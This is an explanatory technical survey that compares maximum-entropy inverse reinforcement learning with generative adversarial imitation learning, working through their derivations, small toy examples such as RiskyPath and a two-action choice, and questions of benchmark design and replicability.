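# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning: single-task performance, replicability and what each recovers

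## Learning from demonstrations: the problem and the two families

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person steering a robot arm or, in much of the research, another program that already does the task well. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses the recordings to infer a reward function, a numerical score under which the expert's behaviour makes sense, and then derives behaviour from that score. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, skips the separate search for a reward and trains the learner against a classifier that is itself trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The two methods start from the same data and share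 much of their theory, but published comparisons differ on which performs better, and other teams have had trouble reproducing GAIL's results.

### The vocabulary, on a small example

Both methods take their terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a toy task called RiskyPath for testing such methods, and it is small enough to illustrate all of these terms. An agent has to get from a start point to a goal. The safe road passes through a halfway point and takes two steps. The shortcut takes one step but is equally likely to end at the goal or in a pit. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into the pit gives a reward of −100. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the episode ends when the agent reaches either one.

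The four places are the *states*. The *actions* at the start are "safe" and "shortcut"; at the halfway point the only action is "onward". The *transition* probabilities determine where each action leads, and here only the shortcut is random. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* function assigns a number to each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over an episode. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. The safe road's reward of 1 arrives one step late, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9. The shortcut's return averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. A *demonstration* of the safe road would be the sequence start, safe, halfway, onward, goal, with no rewards included.

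The remaining term, the *occupancy measure*, is less familiar and matters more for what follows. It records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. In the notation of Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, it is

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where π is the policy and P(sₜ = s) is the chance of being in state s at step t. Take a policy that picks the safe road three times in four. Its occupancy measure is 0.75 for "safe at the start", 0.25 for "shortcut at the start", and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 for "onward at halfway". Multiplying each entry by its average reward gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−49.5) + 0.675 × 1 = −11.7, which is that policy's expected return.

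The same sum works for any reward function, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under every reward, including one that nobody has written down. Ho and Ermon also rely on an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure has therefore reproduced the expert's policy.

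### Why copy an expert, and how copying drifts

The reward in RiskyPath takes one line to write, which is unusual. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot putting a peg in a hole using camera pixels, a simple goal that still needs a non-trivial reward function. People can walk and drive without being able to say what reward each moment should receive. Demonstrations of these tasks are also easy to collect in large numbers, since a car maker can record its customers driving. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that a learner with demonstrations does not have to discover good behaviour by exploring, which reduces the data it needs and often makes training much more stable.

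The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Training usually maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions and doesn't require running the policy in the environment. When the policy does run, its own actions affect which states come next, so it can reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving in the late 1980s, had this problem. A competent driver never strays far from the path, so the recordings didn't show how to get back to it.

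Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard estimate of the damage. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps. The first error can occur at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T remaining steps. The expected number of extra bad steps can therefore reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and episodes of 100 steps, that is 10 bad steps per episode, where independent errors would have produced 0.1. Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the states it reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. Neither MaxEnt IRL nor GAIL assumes that an expert is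 available to answer such questions.

How bad the drift is in practice remains somewhat unsettled. The T² estimate is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues showed that it partly reflects the choice of loss. Cloning with the log-probability loss need not get worse as episodes lengthen if the policy class contains the expert's policy, the total reward per episode stays within a fixed range, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloning did not get worse with longer episodes.

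By contrast, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that on some tasks with continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings makes an error that exceeds its error on the expert's own states by a factor exponential in the episode length. This holds even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In one such system they simulated, applying no control at all ended up outperforming every learned policy. The proof does not cover more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, or cloning from sufficiently varied demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, so the exponential case is not the typical one.

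Simchowitz and colleagues' result bears on the comparison of MaxEnt IRL with GAIL in another way. Ho and Ermon explain the immunity of inverse reinforcement learning to compounding error by its habit of scoring whole trajectories, where cloning fits one decision at a time. But the exponential bound also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot practise in the environment. Scoring trajectories is evidently not enough; the practice does much of the work. MaxEnt IRL in its usual modern form and GAIL both have it, since both run the learner's policy during training and correct it in the states it really reaches. (The original MaxEnt IRL gets the same benefit by calculation, because it assumes that the transition probabilities are known.)

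### Two families

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that would lead a reinforcement learner to behave like the expert, and then optimises it. Far too many reward functions qualify. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) IRL narrows the choice by assuming that demonstrations become exponentially more likely as their reward rises. The classic procedure is slow because each revision of the reward requires a new run of reinforcement learning, called the *inner loop*, to find out what behaviour the new reward produces. The procedure returns a reward function and a corresponding policy.

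The other family adjusts the policy directly until its behaviour matches the expert's. Ho and Ermon objected that inverse reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation to learn a reward function when the user often wants only the actions, and that researchers often judge the reward by those actions. GAIL trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the policy, and uses its output as a temporary reward for the policy. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy, without running reinforcement learning to completion between updates, and produces a policy.

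The two families overlap. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, classify GAIL as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains much as GAIL does, but structures its discriminator so that a MaxEnt reward can be extracted from it. A claim that "IRL" beat or lost to "adversarial imitation" therefore means little unless the reader knows which programs were compared.

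### What a single-task benchmark measures

Most comparisons in this field use a *single-task benchmark*, in which the demonstrations and the evaluation share one environment and one goal. Researchers train the learner on the demonstrations, run its policy, and score it with the task's true reward, which the learner never received. They often rescale the score so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

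Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, object that this amounts to training on the test set. The goal in most of the popular simulated robot tasks is to run forward, and the starting positions hardly vary, so a learner can score highly by reproducing the demonstrations precisely, without learning anything about what the expert was trying to achieve. Their own suite gives demonstrations in one arrangement of coloured blocks and tests in others, with blocks moved, recoloured or added. Standard methods overfitted badly to the original arrangement.

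Single-task scores show whether a method can copy one behaviour in one place, which is often what a user wants to know. But they are weak evidence about the reward function, because a method that has inferred the expert's goal and one that has only copied the expert's movements can get identical scores on a single task.

### Three senses of replication

Complaints that a result "does not replicate" can refer to quite different failures. Papers define terms such as "replicable" differently, so it is easier to describe what the team repeating the work did. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use "reproducibility" when another team gets the result with the original code and data, and "replicability" when the code, the data or both are different. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in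 Machine Learning Research*, call a result "robust" if it holds with new code on the same data, and "replicable" if it holds on different data.

A replication may have *rerun the original code*. If the results match, this shows that the reported numbers came from that program and did not depend on one computer or one lucky *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices. But a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code.

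It may have *re-implemented the method* from its published description. This is a harder test, because a paper rarely describes everything its program does. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to re-implement 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Missing details surely explain some of this gap, but authors who expect their work to hold up may also be more willing to help.

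A replication may also test whether *the same ranking of methods* appears in a new setup, with other tasks, another simulator or another tuning budget. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) put several imitation methods, including GAIL, in one codebase with equal tuning budgets, and found that the order of most methods changed from one simulated robot to the next. A changed ranking weakens the claim that one method is better in general, which is usually the claim people remember, but it does not show that any earlier number was wrong. The study also shows that the different senses of replication can be hard to separate, since it used the reward formula from AIRL for GAIL, and a strict reader could say that the original GAIL was never tested.

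### A choice between two actions

The robots in these benchmarks are too complex to illustrate what each method does, but a problem with one state and two actions, A and B, is simple enough. Each episode ends after one choice. In 100 recorded episodes, the expert chose A 80 times and B 20 times.

This example has only one state, so the learner cannot drift and discounting has no effect. The occupancy measure is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Behavioural cloning picks the probability p of choosing A that maximises 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 80/p = 20/(1 − p), so p = 0.8, and cloning recovers the expert's frequencies exactly.

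Inferring the reward is harder. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the expert's average return is 0.8, while a policy that always chose A would get 1. Any reward that puts A above B, even slightly, makes "always A" the best policy and leaves the 20 choices of B unexplained. If the two actions are worth the same, every policy is optimal and the preference for A is a coincidence. Inferring a reward from these 100 choices therefore requires an account of why a good decision-maker would sometimes choose B, whether by mistake or through deliberate randomness, but matching the behaviour only requires copying the 80 to 20 split.

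### The questions in dispute

Comparing the two methods means answering three questions. The first is whether MaxEnt IRL does better than GAIL on single tasks, and if so, why. The second is why GAIL's results are hard to replicate, and in which of the senses above. The third is what each method recovers beyond a policy that performs well in its training environment.

The claim that MaxEnt IRL has an advantage over GAIL is contested. Ni and colleagues, a main source for it, reported that on simulated robots with one expert trajectory, MaxEnt IRL and their own method, f-IRL, converged much faster on most tasks than f-MAX-RKL, an adversarial relative of GAIL. They called MaxEnt IRL "a strong baseline". Other comparisons have found no gap, or a gap in GAIL's favour. The versions of MaxEnt IRL tested also differ considerably. Ni and colleagues' version used a neural network for the reward and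 a modern reinforcement learning algorithm in the inner loop, while the original tabular version that Freire and colleagues tested could run only on small tasks about the size of RiskyPath.

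## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward

Inferring a reward from the two-action example requires an explanation for the 20 choices of B. MaxEnt IRL explains them by assuming that the expert is more likely to choose better behaviour but doesn't always act optimally. A formula gives the probability of each behaviour under any candidate reward. A reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour if the expert is assumed to be optimal, but under MaxEnt IRL it implies that the expert acts at random, so clearly non-random demonstrations are evidence against it.

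### Matching the expert's feature counts

The method began with taxi drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn why drivers in Pittsburgh preferred some routes to others. They described each stretch of road by *features* such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and assumed that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its feature counts, for example the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. If f(τ) stands for the counts along a trajectory τ, and θ for the weights, the reward of the whole trajectory is

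R(τ) = θ · f(τ).

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if a learner's average feature counts equal the expert's, its average reward also equals the expert's, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without finding out what the expert values, provided that the features cover those values.

Matching the counts does not settle how to behave, though. Suppose three routes lead to the airport, one by motorway and two by local roads of the same length and type, and drivers take the motorway 60% of the time. A learner that also takes the motorway 60% of the time matches the feature counts however it divides the other 40% between the local roads. Ziebart and colleagues settled such cases with the *principle of maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957: among all the distributions that fit the facts, choose the one with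 the highest entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ).

Entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly, so the principle gives each local road a 20% probability. Any other split would favor some local roads over others without evidence from the feature counts.

The general answer takes a few lines of calculus. The learner assigns a probability p(τ) to every trajectory so as to maximise H(p), on the conditions that its expected feature counts equal the expert's average, f̃, and that the probabilities sum to 1. Attaching a multiplier to each condition gives

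−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + θ · (Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ (Σ p(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives log p(τ) = θ · f(τ) + λ − 1, and therefore

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(θ).

Z(θ), the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameters θ began as multipliers that enforce the match. Reading them as reward weights is an interpretation, but a natural one, because trajectories with equal reward are equally likely and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

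The formula applies to whole trajectories, which affects the probability each route gets. Some earlier methods applied an exponential to each action separately, based on the value of the best route available after that action. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The action-by-action model gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others, and these percentages change for the return trip. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

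### Fitting the weights

Maximising entropy under these conditions gives the same θ as maximising the probability of the demonstrations under the formula. The average log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f(τ) under the model, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E[f(τ)],

the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the learner does, the weight on motorway miles goes up. With deterministic transitions L has no false peaks, so simply following the gradient leads to the best weights, and at that point the counts match.

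In the two-action example, the features record which action the expert took, and the weights are the two rewards, r_A and r_B. The model gives A the probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). With both rewards at zero, the learner picks each action half the time. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for r_A and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for r_B. A step of size 1 makes r_A 0.6 higher than r_B, and the learner then picks A about 65% of the time. A second step raises that to 71%. The updates shrink toward zero as the learner approaches 80%, which requires exp(r_A − r_B) = 4, or a gap of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

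Only the difference between the two rewards matters here, since adding 10 to both doesn't change the predicted choices. Longer tasks leave further ambiguities. An expert who chose A 99 times in 100 would produce a difference of ln 99 ≈ 4.6. That difference depends on both how much better A is and how rarely the expert makes mistakes, and the demonstrations alone can't separate the two.

The fitted policy is the same 80 to 20 split that behavioural cloning found, so the reward has added nothing yet. It becomes useful in larger tasks, because the weight on a feature applies wherever that feature occurs, including in states that the demonstrations never visited. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on the taxi data, which had more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted weights for 22 features on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted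 the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. On average, the predictions matched 78.8% of a route's distance. The best action-by-action model reached 77.7%, an older IRL method called maximum margin planning 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route 72.4%. The lead over the action-by-action model was small but statistically significant.

### When outcomes are random

Transitions in a road network are deterministic, so a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For tasks with random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption fails in RiskyPath, the toy task with the safe road and the shortcut. With the true rewards and no discounting, the safe road gets a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.72, and the shortcut gets 0.5 × exp(1) + 0.5 × exp(−100)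 ≈ 1.36. The model therefore predicts that the expert takes the shortcut one time in three, even though the shortcut's average return is −49.5.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. A lucky outcome then looks like one the agent can choose by giving up log 2 ≈ 0.69 in reward, but in reality no policy can make the shortcut succeed more than half the time. With heavy discounting (γ below about 0.31), the formula makes the shortcut the more likely choice, although the safe road has the higher expected return.

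Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the problem to the information on which the model conditions. Ordinary conditional entropy treats the whole sequence of states as available from the start, including states that depend on chance events still to come. An agent at the start of RiskyPath has no such information. They replaced it with *causal entropy*, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far:

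H = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Maximising this quantity while matching the feature counts gives maximum causal entropy IRL, or MCE IRL. Its solution is a policy, which a pair of equations defines. In the discounted form that Gleave and Toyer use, they are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Q is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing with the same policy, and s′ is the next state. These are the standard equations of reinforcement learning with one change: V would normally be the largest Q among the available actions, and here a "soft" maximum takes its place. For two actions worth 10 and 0 the soft maximum is barely above 10. For two actions worth 1 and 0 it is 1.31, with the excess acting as a bonus for keeping both options in play.

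The causal version fixes the problem with the term E[V(s′)], which averages the values of the possible outcomes. The 2008 version averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, so a good outcome outweighs a terrible one. For the shortcut in RiskyPath, the causal version gives −49.5 and the 2008 version gives 0.31. Under the causal model, the chance that the expert takes the shortcut is about 1 in 10²². The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic, because each action then has only one possible outcome, so the change does not affect the taxi results.

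Ziebart and colleagues also proved in the 2010 paper that the causal distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, among predictors that know the feature averages and see the states one at a time. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with noisy dynamics, using five flawed demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the flawed flying optimal. The controller from the causal method did better than the demonstrations because it optimised the inferred cost and left out the noise.

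Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) later defended the 2008 formula in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They agree that its original derivation for random transitions was heuristic, and they supply a rigorous one. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts, the formula picks the one closest to what the environment's transition probabilities alone would produce. This derivation doesn't answer the objection from RiskyPath, because it searches over every distribution on trajectories, including those in which the shortcut succeeds more often than the transition probabilities allow.

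### The tabular algorithm, step by step

When the states and actions fit in a table, MCE IRL repeatedly computes the policy for the current reward, calculates how often that policy visits each state, and adjusts the reward. RiskyPath is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the expert takes the safe road nine times in ten. The features record whether an episode ends at the goal or in the pit, and the rewards for these outcomes, r_G and r_P, both start at zero. Again, there is no discounting.

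*Soft value iteration* works backwards from the end of the episode, applying the equations for Q and V to every state. With both rewards at zero, "safe" and "shortcut" each have a Q of 0, so the policy picks each half the time.

A forward pass then follows this policy from the start and adds up the *visitation counts*, the probability of being in each state at each step. The learner reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the pit with probability 0.25. The expert reaches the goal with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the pit with probability 0.05.

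The reward update uses the difference, so a step of size 1 raises r_G to 0.20 and lowers r_P to −0.20. In the next round, the safe road has a Q of 0.20 and the shortcut still has a Q of 0, so the learner picks the safe road 55% of the time. The cycle repeats until the learner matches the expert's 90%, with r_G = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and r_P ≈ −2.2.

These rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly but are far from the true values of 1 and −100. If the expert followed the model and the pit's true reward were −100, the expert would almost never take the shortcut, so under the model, one lapse in ten is evidence that the pit is fairly mild. How closely the fitted reward resembles the true one depends on whether the expert's mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

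The 2008 algorithm has the same backward and forward passes as the causal version, but uses sums of exponentials instead of soft values. Its published form has another flaw, which Snoswell and colleagues found and Ziebart confirmed to them, in that it computes the visitation counts only approximately. Most public implementations copied this flaw. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, an exact version of the same model learned better rewards. Test results for "the original MaxEnt IRL" may therefore depend on which code the testers used, even on a small task.

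### What stops the exact method from scaling

The table limits the method because soft value iteration has to update every state in it. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 14 quantities to track. Dividing each into just ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states.

The exact method also needs the transition probabilities to average over next states in the backward pass and to propagate probability in the forward pass. Nobody can specify these probabilities for a robot that handles unfamiliar objects. The partition function sums over trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. The backward pass avoids listing them only because it can work through a table state by state. With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral that has no general solution. Each small change to the reward also requires rerunning the inner loop, which can take hours of practice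 on a physical robot.

Features are a further obstacle, this time for the people using the method. Gleave and Habryka point out that choosing features whose weighted sum gives a suitable reward may be most of the work, which defeats the purpose of inferring the reward. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The gradient keeps its shape:

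∇L = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_learner[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The method adjusts the network so that it assigns more reward to what the expert does and less to what the learner does. A network has no fixed list of features to match, so the maximum-entropy argument no longer applies as it stands. The likelihood argument still applies, and Gleave and Toyer note that the method seems to work well in practice.

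### Guided cost learning: samples in place of sums

The expert's term in that gradient is easy to estimate by averaging over the demonstrations. The learner's term requires trajectories from the best soft policy for the current reward, which the inner loop finds. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates the learner's term without running the inner loop to completion.

Their starting point was *importance sampling*, a standard way of averaging over one distribution with samples from another. Draw M trajectories from any convenient distribution q, and weight each one by exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), so that trajectories which q produces too often count for less. The average weight estimates the partition function:

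Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

In the two-action example, with rewards of ln 4 and 0, the true Z is 4 + 1 = 5. If q picks the actions with equal probability, every A gets a weight of 4 / 0.5 = 8 and every B a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. Half the samples are of each kind on average, so the mean weight is 5, which equals Z. A's share of the total weight is 80%, which is the probability the model gives A, even though the samples came from q. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so we only need to run the robot and record what happens.

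The estimate becomes unreliable when q rarely produces good trajectories, because it then depends on a few samples with very large weights. Earlier sampling methods kept q fixed. Finn and colleagues improved q during training, using reinforcement learning to push it towards trajectories that score highly under the current reward. Each round of their algorithm collects a few trajectories from the current controller, updates the reward with all the samples so far, and then improves the controller by a limited amount. The reward can therefore change before reinforcement learning has finished, and both updates use the same robot runs.

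With small batches, the method's objective could grow without bound unless the pool of samples also included the demonstrations. The method also needed two penalties on the neural reward. One discouraged abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory, and the other favoured steady progress towards the end of a demonstration. The second penalty suits tasks with a definite goal, such as placing an object, better than tasks such as running.

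Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot learned to place a dish in a rack in 100% of trials and to pour almonds into a cup in 84.7%. Relative entropy IRL, a similar method that samples from a fixed distribution, had success rates of 0% and 10% with the same kind of neural reward. A simpler reward without the hidden layers failed at pouring altogether. When the team trained a new controller from scratch on the finished pouring reward, the success rate fell to 34%. The learned reward was accurate mainly around the trajectories that the robot had practised, so on this task the controller was more useful than the reward. The experiment compared guided cost learning with older sampling methods but no adversarial ones, so it isn't direct evidence of how the method compares with GAIL.

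### What "MaxEnt IRL" means in deep-learning benchmarks

Later, simpler versions use soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018, as the inner loop. SAC trains a policy network to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, the same problem that soft value iteration solves with a table. It learns from stored past experience and handles continuous actions. The program then runs the trained policy, treats its trajectories as samples from the model, and takes the difference between the demonstrations' average and the samples' average to get the gradient.

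This is the "MaxEnt IRL" that did well in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. Their reward is a neural network with two hidden layers that takes only the state as input, not the action, and its output stays between −10 and 10. In each round, SAC trains for ten episodes on the current reward, starting from the previous round's networks and keeping the old experience. The reward network then takes a single gradient step. Ten episodes are far too few to learn to walk from scratch, but the reward barely changes between rounds, so the policy only has to adjust to a small change.

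In principle, this shortcut can make the reward gradient inaccurate, because a policy that lags behind the reward doesn't produce the trajectories that the gradient requires. Guided cost learning corrects for the lag with importance weights, but Ni and colleagues describe no such correction in their baseline. They did use SAC for the rival methods too. Otherwise, any advantage over those methods could have come from a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

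The benchmark program shares little with the 2008 taxi algorithm beyond the objective and the form of the gradient. It is a neural version that alternates between small reward updates and small policy updates, much as GAIL does, which mostly removes the slow inner loop that Ho and Ermon criticized. A high score for "MaxEnt IRL" on a simulated robot is therefore evidence about the neural version, and the tabular algorithm's failure on a toy task with random transitions isn't evidence against it.

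### The objective: forward KL divergence over trajectories

Researchers often summarise all of these versions in one phrase: MaxEnt IRL minimises the *forward KL divergence over trajectories*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Writing p_E for the expert's distribution over trajectories and p_θ for the model's, the forward version is

KL(p_E ‖ p_θ) = Σ p_E(τ) log [p_E(τ) / p_θ(τ)].

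Splitting the logarithm separates the divergence into two terms. The first depends only on the expert, and the second is minus the average log-probability of the expert's trajectories under the model. Only the second changes with θ, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood. In the two-action example, the divergence starts at 0.19, when the learner picks each action half the time, and falls to zero when the learner matches the expert's 80 to 20 split.

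"Forward" means that the average is taken over the expert's behaviour. A learner that never chose B would have an infinite forward divergence, because it would give zero probability to something the expert did. The reverse divergence averages over the learner's behaviour and would be only ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, since everything this learner does is something the expert often did. Minimising the forward divergence therefore pushes a learner to cover everything in the demonstrations, while minimising the reverse divergence can produce one that copies a single common behaviour and ignores the rest. Both divergences are zero when the learner matches the expert perfectly, so the choice between them matters only when the match is imperfect, as it usually is for neural networks with limited training.

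"Over trajectories" means that the comparison covers whole sequences of states and actions. According to Ni and colleagues, GAIL's objective uses a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and applies it to individual state-action pairs.

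## How generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL by asking what policy results from inferring a reward with MCE IRL and then running reinforcement learning on it. That policy's occupancy measure is close to the expert's, so they looked for a way to bring the two measures together directly. They chose one of many ways to measure this closeness, and that choice leads to GAIL's discriminator.

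### From inferring a reward to matching behaviour

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, their version of MCE IRL chooses r to minimise

ψ(r) + max_π {E_π[r] + H(π)} − E_expert[r].

The expectations are the returns of a policy π and of the expert, and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy. The *regulariser* ψ penalises some reward functions more than others. Without it, the formula favours rewards under which no policy does much better than the expert. Ho and Ermon add the penalty because they allow any function of state and action as a reward, which easily overfits a few demonstrations.

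Running reinforcement learning on the chosen reward then gives a policy. Both stages work on the same quantity,

L(π, r) = E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r) − H(π).

IRL looks for the reward that makes L large, knowing that the policy will respond by making it small, and reinforcement learning computes that response. L is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, so the order of the two searches doesn't matter. Either order leads to a *saddle point*, a policy and a reward where changing only one of them can't improve its side of L. We can therefore search for the policy directly, by minimising

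max_r {Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) r(s, a) − ψ(r)} − H(π),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. The part in braces measures how far apart they are, using whichever reward shows the difference most clearly.

With no penalty, the learner must match the expert exactly. In the two-action example, the expert picks A 80% of the time. If the learner picks each action half the time, a reward of k for A and −k for B gives a mismatch of 0.3k + 0.3k = 0.6k, which grows without limit as k grows. The mismatch stays finite only if the learner picks A exactly 80% of the time. The rewards act as multipliers that enforce the match, as the feature weights did in the 2008 derivation.

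An exact match isn't practical for a robot. A few recordings cover a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and the learner would have to avoid all the others just because they are missing from the data. Older methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's, go to the opposite extreme and allow only weighted sums of a few chosen features as rewards. They scale to large tasks but miss any difference that the features don't cover. In the airport example, the two local roads had the same length and type, so these methods can't distinguish an expert who always takes one from an expert who alternates.

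### A penalty that produces a classifier

Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any reward function that is positive everywhere, and averages a simple function over the expert's state-action pairs:

ψ(r) = E_expert[g(r)], where g(r) = r − log(1 − exp(−r)).

The penalty is enormous for rewards near zero, lowest at r = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and then grows roughly in proportion to the reward. It looks arbitrary until we write each reward as r = −log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. Then g becomes −log D − log(1 − D), some terms cancel, and the mismatch becomes

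max_D {E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))]}.

This is the standard score for a classifier that gives the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert. Finding the reward that best exposes the mismatch is therefore the same task as training the best classifier. (Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that the pair came from the learner. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) uses the reverse convention, as do most modern programs, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).)

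Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same expression in 2014 to define *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces samples, such as images, while a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy is the generator, and the state-action pairs it visits are the samples.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

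D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

Substituting it into the score gives, apart from a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with their average, m:

D_JS = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m).

(The usual definition halves this sum.) The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and unlike the forward KL divergence, it stays finite when the learner never does something that the expert did. GAIL's full objective is to minimise D_JS − λH(π), where λ weights the entropy.

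The derivation from MCE IRL sets λ to 1. In the two-action example, the learner would then choose A about 61% of the time instead of 80%, because the entropy term favours an even split and the new penalty allows some mismatch with the expert. With λ = 0.001, the learner settles within 0.05 percentage points of 80%. MCE IRL avoids this conflict because it maximises entropy only among policies that already match the expert. Ho and Ermon left out the entropy term (λ = 0) on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm.

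### The training loop

In each round, GAIL runs the current policy and records the state-action pairs it visits. It then updates the discriminator with one gradient step to better separate these pairs from the expert's. Finally, it gives each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D) and improves the policy with one step of *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies.

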